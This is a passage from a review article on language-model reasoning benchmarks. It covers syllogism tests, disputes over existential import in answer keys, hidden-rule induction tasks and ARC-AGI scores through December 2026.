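The table compares these systems with language models working alone. It also includes Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) tested this model alone and with Prover9, a program that proves theorems in formal logic. The Qwen results come from the team's own practice questions, so the two Qwen rows can safely be compared only with each other.

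| System | English | English, irrelevant premises | 12 languages | 12 languages, irrelevant premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with table | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 84.2% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3 4B with Prover9 | 95.8% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |

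Qwen's main difficulty was deciding whether the conclusion followed. When it translated the sentences into logical formulas and then judged the formulas itself, it got 79% right. Having the theorem prover Prover9 judge the formulas instead raised this to 96%.

A theorem prover helps only if the translation is good. When Qwen wrote its formulas directly in Prover9's notation instead of the more familiar LaTeX, accuracy fell to 86%, and 18% of the formulas had syntax errors.

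Translation was a bigger problem in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026). The theorem prover Z3 classified only 75% of arguments correctly when it worked from language models' translations. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments but accepted only 52% of valid ones, because a translation error usually makes a valid argument invalid and rarely does the reverse. A majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, without Z3, was 93% accurate. Using Z3 only to settle three-to-two votes raised accuracy to 94%. The project left GPT-OSS-20B out of the vote because it scored poorly in preliminary tests, although it got 99.5% in Poddar and colleagues' study. The gap is probably due to differences in how the two studies prompted the model or read its answers.

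### Measuring bias with 191 questions

The English test had 191 questions, about 48 in each of the four groups, so the score is unstable. One system made a single mistake and scored 57.7, while another made four and scored 95.8, evidently because its mistakes were spread evenly over the groups.

Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect to expect from a system with no bias at all. If the system has the same accuracy a in every group, and each group has N questions, chance alone produces an average content effect of about

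200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN).

For a system with 98% accuracy, this comes to 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half the maximum. By their analysis, only four of the English submissions showed a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

The formula also affects how other teams' results should be interpreted. Gemini 3 Flash on its own had a content effect of 2.1, close to the 2.0 that an unbiased system with the same accuracy would average. Akinfaderin and Diallo report that their tiebreaker cut the content effect from 3.4 to 2.9, but an unbiased system with the voting models' accuracy would average about 4.0 on groups of that size. When calculated from accuracy on the four groups, using the psychologists' definition, the voting models' belief bias is less than one point.

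Some of the errors are also open to dispute. Kartáč and colleagues checked their system's 21 errors on 500 training questions and found that the answer key was wrong for ten of them. They found no such mistakes in the test set, but six of the system's ten errors there involved disputed interpretations. For example, they took "It is not true that any flower is a plant" to mean that some flowers aren't plants, whereas the key requires "no flowers are plants".

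Muhamad and colleagues give an example of what they call plausibility bias in Gemini 3 Flash. Given the premises that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle, the model accepted the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. The answer key marks this argument as invalid. But under the competition's assumption that "all S are P" implies that some S exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The argument's only fault is that it isn't a proper syllogism, because "bikes" appears in all three statements. Belief may still have influenced the model, but its answer was logically correct.

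### Other languages, extra premises and obligations

Translation and irrelevant premises each had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but together they reduced its accuracy to 87%. Muhamad and colleagues report that irrelevant premises about related subjects often distracted the model. Some of the multilingual errors may come from the translations. In one Spanish question, the first premise is about "llave", which can mean a key or a wrench, and the second is about "llave inglesa", an adjustable wrench. The model rejected the argument, and the researchers say it misread a negation. But if the two expressions mean different things, the argument has no middle term and the model was right to reject it.

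Models can struggle with wording in English too. *Immediate Inference* (2026) reports that even leading models make systematic errors when drawing a conclusion from a single premise and handle negation and words such as "all" and "some" inconsistently. A model could make such errors in a syllogism before it combines the premises.

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested syllogisms about obligations. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia isn't required to, then Mia isn't a first-year student. An invalid variant uses the same rule to conclude that Mia doesn't have to submit assignments because she isn't a first-year student, although some other rule might require her to. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 78% of the arguments about obligation right and 63% of similar ones about what is certain, where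 guessing would get 50%. It did worst on forms that contain negation, especially the invalid variant.

GPT-4o got 83% of the obligation problems right when their content fitted common sense, 79% when it contradicted common sense, and 73% when it was nonsense. Belief bias alone doesn't explain why the nonsense problems were hardest, since they contain nothing to believe or disbelieve. Unfamiliar words may make an argument harder to follow. The study tested only ordinary language models from 2024, so current reasoning models could do much better.

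### What a perfect score on 256 forms can show

The best models nearly meet the first prediction about rule use, that a system applying rules gives the same verdict on arguments of the same form. Their nearly perfect accuracy on arguments with nonsense words shows that they don't judge these arguments by whether the conclusion is true or by recalling similar facts. On this measure, they are much more logical than the people in the 1983 experiments.

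The models may not work out each answer from the meanings of "all", "no" and "some". The 24 valid forms appear in many logic textbooks, so a model could have memorised them and need only recognise which form an argument has. That would still require some abstraction, since the model has to ignore the subject matter and identify the terms, but no derivation. The trained classifier got a perfect score in English without writing any steps, even in a version with no special training against bias.

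Longer syllogisms would separate the two possibilities better. With n premises linking a chain of terms, there are n + 1 statements, each of one of four types, and each premise can mention its two terms in either order, which gives 4ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ forms. Two premises give 256 forms, five give 131,072 and ten give more than four billion. A model that had only memorised a table of two-premise forms would fail on most of the longer ones unless it could also chain the table's entries together, which is a kind of rule use. ProLong's proofs suggest that the best models can chain rules in this way, although those proofs use "if" rules rather than "all" and "some".

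## When the answer key is in dispute: two logics for "all"

Nine of the 24 valid forms of syllogism depend on existential import, the convention that "all S are P" implies that some S exist. Aristotle's logic includes it, while modern logic, following the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole, leaves it out. A model can therefore lose marks on a syllogism test without making a logical error.

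### Unicorns and empty classes

Suppose that all unicorns are hairy animals. Does it follow that some hairy animals are unicorns? If U stands for "is a unicorn" and H for "is a hairy animal", modern logic writes the two statements like this:

- Premise: ∀x (Ux → Hx), or "for every x, if x is a unicorn, then x is a hairy animal".
- Conclusion: ∃x (Hx ∧ Ux), or "there is an x that is both a hairy animal and a unicorn".

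Modern logic counts an "if" statement of this kind as true whenever the "if" part is false, so the premise is true in a world without unicorns. The conclusion says that a unicorn exists, so it is false in that world. This counterexample shows that the inference is invalid.

Aristotelian logic in effect adds the premise ∃x Ux, or "there is at least one unicorn". Under the original premise, that unicorn is a hairy animal, so the conclusion follows.

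Each answer is correct under one meaning of "all", and ordinary English uses both meanings. Someone who says "all my children are asleep" presumably has children, but a rule that all latecomers pay a fine can be in force even if nobody is ever late.

### Fifteen forms or twenty-four

The table lists the nine disputed forms. In each name, the letters stand for the types of the major premise, minor premise and conclusion, and the number is the figure.

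| Form | Major premise | Minor premise | Conclusion | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAI-1 | All M are P | All S are M | Some S are P | S |
| EAO-1 | No M are P | All S are M | Some S are not P | S |
| EAO-2 | No P are M | All S are M | Some S are not P | S |
| AEO-2 | All P are M | No S are M | Some S are not P | S |
| AEO-4 | All P are M | No M are S | Some S are not P | S |
| AAI-3 | All M are P | All M are S | Some S are P | M |
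| EAO-3 | No M are P | All M are S | Some S are not P | M |
| EAO-4 | No P are M | All M are S | Some S are not P | M |
| AAI-4 | All P are M | All M are S | Some S are P | P |

All nine draw a "some" conclusion from premises that contain only "all" and "no". In modern logic, those premises are true if all three classes are empty, but the conclusion is false because it requires something to exist. The other 15 forms avoid this problem. Ten have a "some" premise, which already requires something to exist, and five have an "all" or "no" conclusion, which doesn't.

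AEO-4 is the trickiest of the nine. An example is "all roses are flowers and no flowers are trees, so some trees are not roses". The conclusion follows only if trees exist, but neither premise begins with "all trees" or "no trees". A traditional logician first turns "no flowers are trees" into "no trees are flowers" and then assumes that there are trees.

This argument is labeled "valid" in the training questions for the SemEval competition, but the theorem prover used by Akinfaderin and Diallo rejected it. The prover should reject even a perfect translation, because their program assumed members only for the first class in each "all" or "no" premise, which here means roses and flowers. Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest instead that a language model mistranslated the premise about flowers and trees, perhaps by reversing it, but reversing it would have made the argument valid.

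In *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited*, Zong and Lin (2024) found that nearly all earlier syllogism datasets relied on an unstated assumption of existential import. They also tested two OpenAI models on all 256 forms. GPT-4o apparently got more than half of the AAI-3 and AAI-4 questions wrong, although its rejections were right by the modern convention. The older GPT-4, by contrast, made almost no errors when both premises were "all" statements.

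### Two answer keys for 9,600 syllogisms

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, graded the same answers by both conventions. AI agents proposed 200 sets of three terms, and other agents checked whether the subject of the conclusion exists, which it does in half of the sets. The researchers put every set into the 24 forms in both English and Chinese, which gave 9,600 syllogisms.

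By the traditional key, all of these syllogisms are valid. By the modern key, a model should accept the 15 undisputed forms and reject the other nine. If a model accepts a share v of the undisputed arguments and a share d of the disputed ones, its scores are:

- Traditional: (15v + 9d) / 24
- Modern: (15v + 9(1 − d)) / 24

GPT-5 accepted every undisputed argument and rejected every disputed one, so v = 1 and d = 0. Its modern score is 24/24 (100%) and its traditional score is 15/24 (62.5%). Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, accepted almost everything, and its scores were reversed, at 62.5% modern and 100% traditional.

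A high traditional score is weak evidence of Aristotelian reasoning, because the test has no arguments that both logics reject. A high modern score is harder to get by accident, but a model could get one by simply rejecting any argument that concludes "some" from premises with only "all" and "no". GPT-5's result shows that it applies one convention reliably, but not that it derives each verdict.

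Zang and colleagues also report a consistency score, which is the share of the 24 forms on which a model gives the same verdict for all 100 sets of terms in a group. The table shows results in English. The first three columns of scores are for subjects that exist.

| Model | Traditional key | Modern key | Consistency | Disputed arguments rejected, subject exists | Disputed arguments rejected, subject doesn't exist |
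|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 99.0% | 79% | 97% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 97.3% | 71% | 93% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 67% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 62.5% | 99.9% | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 64.8% | 97.7% | 75% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 85.5% | 69.6% | 4% | 29% | 21% |
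| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.5% | 65.7% | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 63.0% | 88% | 2% | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every undisputed argument, but on eight of the nine disputed forms its verdict depended on the terms. A system that applies rules would apply one convention consistently, so the inconsistency is a failure of rule use whichever answer key is right.

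### Size, reasoning training and prompts

Zang and colleagues conclude that models shift from traditional to modern logic as they get larger, and that reasoning training speeds up the shift. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rejected 94% of the disputed arguments, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. The Llama and Gemma models, none of which had this training, mostly stayed with traditional logic even at their largest sizes.

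The evidence on size is more mixed. Among Qwen's reasoning models, the one with 8 billion parameters rejected 94% of the disputed arguments, the one with 14 billion rejected 67%, and the one with 32 billion rejected 59%. Among its ordinary models, Qwen3-32B rejected 23% and Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 96%, although they are almost the same size. Those two have different architectures and may also have had different training.

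The prompt's wording also mattered a lot. The Qwen figures above come from a prompt that began with a question about whether the three terms were empty sets, which draws attention to the point in dispute. Without that question, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rejected 66% of the disputed arguments about existing subjects, and the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B rejected 71%.

Telling the ordinary Qwen3-8B to think step by step didn't produce the full shift, as it still rejected only 32%. But the ordinary Qwen3-235B rejected nearly all when given the same instruction, so prompting seems to fall short mainly in smaller models.

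Distillation, which trains a smaller model on text that a larger one wrote, had even less effect. DeepSeek-R1 rejected about 69% of the disputed arguments, but three models distilled from its written reasoning rejected only 1% to 11%, so they had not picked up its convention.

Zang and colleagues also argue that a model shifts to modern logic more easily if it already leans that way before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. Before that training, Qwen3-8B rejected 43% of the disputed arguments and accepted 84% of the undisputed ones. But Qwen3-30B-A3B went from rejecting 3% of the disputed arguments to rejecting 96% after instruction training, so a model can shift without an early leaning.

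The researchers describe the shift as progress towards more rigorous reasoning, but a model that always applied existential import would be just as rigorous as one that never did. Consistency on the disputed forms is better evidence of rigour, provided that the model can also reject arguments that are invalid in both logics.

### When the subject doesn't exist

Gemini 3 Pro rejected 97% of the disputed arguments about things that exist and only 4% of those about things that don't. One would expect a model to accept more of the arguments about real things, because in five of the nine forms, knowing that the subject exists supplies the missing premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

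Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when a class has no members, so models use traditional logic instead. This explanation isn't very convincing for unicorns, since the real world has none and is therefore already a counterexample. Models may instead treat unicorns as existing within a story, where the traditional reading is natural.

The labels on the two groups could also have been swapped by mistake, in which case the results would look like a sensible use of background knowledge. The paper's caption and discussion agree about which group is which, so there is no direct sign of a swap, but checking a few of Gemini's answers would show whether one happened.

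### Rereading earlier syllogism scores

How much a strictly modern model loses under a traditional key depends on which forms the test includes. If it makes no other mistakes, it scores:

- 62.5% if the test covers only the 24 traditionally valid forms, equally often
- 81% if half of the arguments are invalid and the valid half covers those 24 forms equally
- 96.5% if the test covers all 256 forms equally

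SemEval's organisers confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that its answer key follows traditional logic. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 98.4% on the English test without help, so it can't have rejected many of the disputed arguments there.

Existential import could partly explain why OpenAI's open reasoning models scored only 65.5% to 80% in Akinfaderin and Diallo's preliminary tests on the competition's training data. If these models follow the same convention as GPT-5, their answers would disagree with the key on every disputed form. But the researchers found only seven EAO-3 arguments and no AAI-3 arguments among the 960 training questions, so the disputed forms may be too rare to affect the scores much. Breaking down the models' errors by form would show whether they are.

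The explanation works less well for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 80B, which accepted only 43% of the valid arguments in the belief-bias test by Poddar and colleagues. In Zang and colleagues' English test, with the plain prompt, the same model accepted every undisputed argument and rejected 80% to 84% of the disputed ones. The belief-bias test has 19 valid syllogisms, each in four versions. If the model behaved the same way there, about 13 of the 19 would need to have disputed forms to produce the 43% figure.

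Gemini 2.5 Pro's results make this unlikely. It rejected most of the disputed arguments in Zang and colleagues' test, so if 13 of the 19 had been disputed, it should have rejected about half of the valid arguments here. Instead, it accepted 98.6% of the same valid arguments. The prompts may have differed enough to change which convention Gemini followed, so settling the question would still require listing the form of each syllogism and counting Qwen's rejections by form.

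The answer is much less certain for LogiEval's examination questions. The seven models scored between 52% and 73% on syllogisms. A model that strictly followed modern logic would get 62.5% on the 24 forms, which is in the middle of that range. This may be a coincidence. Nobody has reported how many of the questions depend on existential import.

The options in a multiple-choice question also affect which answer a reasoner using modern logic would choose. Suppose all managers are graduates and all managers are drivers. If "some drivers are graduates" is the only plausible option, the reasoner can guess that the examiner assumes managers exist. If "nothing follows" is also an option, the reasoner will choose it and lose the mark.

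Researchers could test this explanation by stating in the prompt that every class mentioned has at least one member. If scores rose mainly on the disputed forms, the convention caused the earlier errors. Otherwise, the models were making other mistakes or the key was wrong for another reason.

### "Some", "something" and wrong labels

The word "some" causes a similar problem. In logic it means "at least one, and possibly all", but in conversation it often suggests "not all". One of Akinfaderin and Diallo's prompts defines "some" as "ONLY SOME, not all", but also lists this form as valid: all birds have feathers, some pets are birds, so some pets have feathers. Under the prompt's definition, the conclusion implies that some pets have no feathers, which doesn't follow from the premises, so a model can't obey both instructions without contradicting itself.

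"Something" can be ambiguous as well. Kartáč and colleagues cite a SemEval question with the premises "Something that is a living organism is a mammal" and that all people are living organisms, and the conclusion that all people are mammals. The conclusion follows if "something" means "anything", as their system interpreted it, but not if it means "at least one thing", the reading needed for the key's answer to be correct.

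Contradictory premises are another difficult case. No interpretation makes them all true, so by Tarski's definition every conclusion follows from them, but many people would call such an argument invalid. Akinfaderin and Diallo's theorem prover returns no verdict on these arguments and leaves them to the language models. Only one of the close votes it was meant to settle involved such premises.

Some labels are wrong. One SemEval training question says that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and concludes that there are no birds that aren't flightless. The argument is valid in both logics but is labeled invalid. Kartáč and colleagues found ten wrong labels, including this one, and there may be more, because they examined only the questions on which their system disagreed with the key. The answer key for FOLIO's logic stories contains similar errors.

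Errors in the answer key matter most when a system is already nearly perfect. Kartáč and colleagues' system disagreed with the key on the ten wrongly labelled questions, on nine where Aristotelian and modern logic differ, and on only two where the system was clearly wrong. Counting only those two as errors would raise its score on the training questions from 95.8% to 99.6%.

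## Tests of finding a hidden rule

In induction, people can dispute the answer key even when nobody has made a mistake. The tester picks a rule, shows some examples that follow it, and asks for either the rule or its result in a new case. Suppose a hidden rule changes strings of letters, and the examples are:

- ba becomes bb
- aa stays aa
- ab stays ab

The string baa could become bba, bbb or bab, depending on the hidden rule. If an "a" turns into "b" whenever the letter before it in the original string is "b", the result is bba. If the rule depends instead on the letter before it in the new string, the first change triggers a second, and the result is bbb. If a final "a" turns into "b" in any string that begins with "b", the result is bab.

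More examples would eliminate some of these rules, but more than one rule would always fit. As with the sequence 2, 4, 8, an answer can therefore fit every example and still be marked wrong because the test's author had another rule in mind, unless the author also restricts which rules are possible.

### Enough examples to settle the rule

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests only rules that replace or delete single letters in a string, depending on a few neighbouring letters. In one family of rules, these neighbours come earlier in the original string. In the second family, they come earlier in the new string that the rule produces, and in the third, they come later in the new string.

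For the first family, if each change depends on a window of k letters, including the letter that changes, the results for all strings of up to k letters are enough to identify the rule. A known algorithm can then find it quickly. With a two-letter alphabet and k = 2, there are six such strings: a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb.

This guarantee holds only if the solver knows which family the rule belongs to. The rule that turns baa into bba and the rule that turns it into bbb agree on all six strings, so a solver who doesn't know whether changes depend on the original string or the new one would need to see longer strings. The number of candidate rules also grows quickly. With three letters and a window of three, there are 27 possible windows and 2,925 ways to choose three that trigger a change, before counting what each letter changes into.

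Hua and colleagues check both whether the model's rule is correct and whether it is the shortest description. Their example of a wordy description splits "change a to b after b" into two rules, one for "a" after "ab" and one for "a" after "bb". But the two versions differ on the string "ba", where only one letter comes before the "a". Even people who design induction tests can confuse two rules that give the same result in almost every case.

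Even the most advanced models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, struggled with these rules. Performance also depended heavily on the number of examples, although a small set was enough in theory to find the rule. Since o3-mini dates from January 2025, these results are weak evidence about current models.

### Games with secret rules

In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid unusual rules in chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. The models read short transcripts of play and had to state the rules. In the chess game, four of the eight types of piece move in ordinary ways and four follow special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the poker game, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind.

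The researchers compared four non-reasoning language models with four reasoning models: GPT-4o with o3, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, Grok-2 with Grok-3 Mini, and Qwen2.5-Max with QwQ-32B. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the special rules, the reasoning models did worse than the non-reasoning ones in all four games. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 25%.

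Size may explain much of this difference. The study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. QwQ-32B and Grok-3 Mini are also small models. The o3 results are therefore the best evidence that written reasoning itself hurt performance.

GPT-4o, one of the models being compared, also decided whether each stated rule matched the real one. A rule that didn't match might also have fitted the transcript. In one poker example, o3 wrongly concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. That rule does explain why five different primes beat three of a kind. Only other hands in the transcript, such as a pair beating five unmatched cards, could have ruled it out.

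Some of the chess questions may not have had enough evidence either. The transcripts are typically 10 to 12 moves long, which is fewer than two moves per type of piece if each move involves one piece. But according to the paper, every piece appears at least three times, so a "move" may mean something else.

**Three ways to fail.** Jin and colleagues describe written reasoning as a series of small corrections to a belief:

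mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γ[α(y − mₖ₋₁) + ε]

Here y is the right answer, mₖ is the model's belief after step k, and γ is how far each step moves that belief. α measures how relevant the model's sub-question is, and ε is random error in answering it. A model can fail by asking irrelevant or misleading sub-questions (α near or below zero), answering them wrongly (large ε), or stopping after the wrong number of steps. The researchers sorted the failures of three reasoning models in all four games.

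| Failure | Share of failures, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Splitting the task badly | 3%–14% |
| Solving a part wrongly | 79%–95% |
| – by using arithmetic where it doesn't belong | 40%–61% |
| – by generalising from too few examples | 10%–29% |
| – by inventing a rule without evidence | 11%–26% |
| Summarising wrongly, by stopping too early or too late | 1%–8% |

Misplaced arithmetic includes treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. Some arithmetic was necessary, though, because several hidden rules involve prime numbers.

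The number of failures is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. The researchers list 1,333 failures for Grok-3 Mini, but the 225 chess transcripts contain only 900 special rules. If each failure is one missed rule, the model must also have missed at least 433 of the 900 ordinary rules, far more than the 10% or less reported for most models. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted several errors in one answer.

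Jin and colleagues also argue that there is a best number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. Their equation doesn't imply this if γ, the average relevance and the amount of noise are the same at every step. Then each change in the expected squared error is a fixed positive multiple of the previous change, so the error either keeps falling or keeps rising. For it to fall and then rise, something must get worse as the steps go on, such as the quality of the sub-questions.

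The researchers then gave the reasoning models a template for splitting up the task, worked examples that avoided numerical guesses, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on three of the special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the ordinary ones. Written reasoning therefore doesn't have to hurt induction. It helped even without such guidance in Zheng and colleagues' list puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 and o1 solved more than DeepSeek-V3 did.

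### Three versions of ARC

The best-known tests of finding a hidden rule are the three versions of ARC-AGI. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns one grid into the other in every pair. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a related test, in which the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

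Progress on the first version was slow until late 2024. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Beger and colleagues report that people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set of these tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds competitions in which systems must run on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on hidden tasks at $0.20 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the startup Poetiq used GPT-5.2 and its own software to score 75% on the public tasks for less than $8 each in December 2025, about seven weeks after that competition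 closed. The winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25% on hidden tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player, who has to find out by acting, what the controls do or what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed it.

The table shows scores on hidden games. The GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the December results, which ARC Prize released on the 4th.

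| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup that preserves hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The first version took about five years to reach 75%, the second nine months and the third six.

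The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, it had to work out the game again each time. It scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in that setup and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning.

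The same model scored 85.1% on the public games, at about $13 per game, inside an agent system described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). That system has a memory and makes the model predict the result of each batch of actions, so every batch tests a hypothesis. The model's three scores differ so much that it is hard to say how good the model itself is at finding rules. The low scores were partly due to forgetting, because a player who can't remember earlier experiments can't learn much from them.

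OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

More reasoning didn't always help GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% at "low", though it scored much higher than either at the highest setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". It could still write notes at "none", so it may have used them to solve the games.

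### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't prove that the model found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style problems, each about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the new grid and a sentence stating the rule.

The models usually received the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour. In this form, o3 got 77% of the grids right without tools and 76% when it could run code. People who saw the problems as pictures got 73%.

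The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. Some captured the intended idea, some fitted the examples for another reason, and some didn't fit the examples. In one problem, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

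| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The models in the table could run code. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules probably reflect how the models reached their answers.

The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids had come from unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but some of them probably did. People also saw colours instead of number codes, so they couldn't have been misled by the size of a code.

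When the models saw pictures, the pattern reversed. With code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems but got only 29% of the grids right. Without code, it got 6% of the grids right. Its main difficulty was reading and reproducing the picture, so the grid score understated its ability to find rules.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than Beger and colleagues did, but did not analyse the models' stated rules. They wrote a program that generates ConceptARC problems and used it to make 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. A rule that works by accident is likely to fail on at least one of the ten grids.

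The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the tasks. On many tasks, Qwen3.5-27B got some grids right and others wrong. Its share of fully correct tasks was below the 63.5% or so expected if it had got either all or none of the grids right on each task, but above the 1% or so expected if each grid had been an independent 63.5% chance. Unintended rules would produce this pattern, but so would the right rule with occasional errors in copying out the grid. Asking the model to state its rule would help to distinguish the two.

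The model did best on tasks about the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and "same and different" (36%). It is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may make fewer of these mistakes. Whether they still rely on unintended rules is an open question.

### Rule finding, search or practice

Models could have improved on ARC by getting better at finding rules in general, by trying many candidates, or by practising on similar puzzles.

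Practice clearly helps models solve ARC puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles, including the examples in the test tasks. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a later network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither network had general knowledge to draw on, so practice with the format must be enough to solve a fair share of these puzzles.

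Small networks trained from scratch on generated tasks have so far done much worse than large reasoning models. In Mondorf and colleagues' test, two such networks scored 18% and 7%, far below the best reasoning model.

Search explains some of the progress too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a program that contains no neural network. It tries short programs and keeps the ones that describe the examples most compactly, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) also searches, but a language model writes the candidate programs. Several agents work separately, test their programs, and pass them to another agent for revision. The system scored 87% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

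Search is part of rule finding, because careful induction means proposing a rule and checking it against the examples. A good reasoner differs from others in that its first few proposals are sensible. The difference between 13% and 87% is probably due mostly to better proposals, although the two systems faced different sets of tasks and Frieder's system used far more computing.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence that models can find unfamiliar rules. The scores are from hidden games, so a model can't have memorised the solutions, and GPT-6 Astra used too few actions to have succeeded by blind trial and error. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its plans, in a compact notation it invented as it played. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added the rules for combat and moving guards as it discovered them, and checked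 its predictions against what happened.

Some of the rise from 0.4% may still come from practice on similar games, since 25 have been public since March. The models that did so badly at first were already good at the earlier grid puzzles, so skill at finding rules in one format didn't fully carry over to another. The memory problem makes it hard to say how much of that skill failed to carry over.

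Fast progress on ARC mostly reflects a real ability to propose and test rules, helped by practice with the format and by software that stores the results. But the evidence covers only a narrow kind of rule. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas a scientist must deal with noisy data and often doesn't know which observations matter.

It is less clear that models find the same rules as people. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues saw signs that models had overfitted to the usual number codes for colours in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Researchers could check this on current models by shuffling the codes between the examples and the test grid and giving the model a key to the new codes. If the rule were "take the middle colour", a model that had understood it would get the same answer as before, while one that sorted the numbers would usually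 get a different one.

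## Analogies altered so that memory does not help

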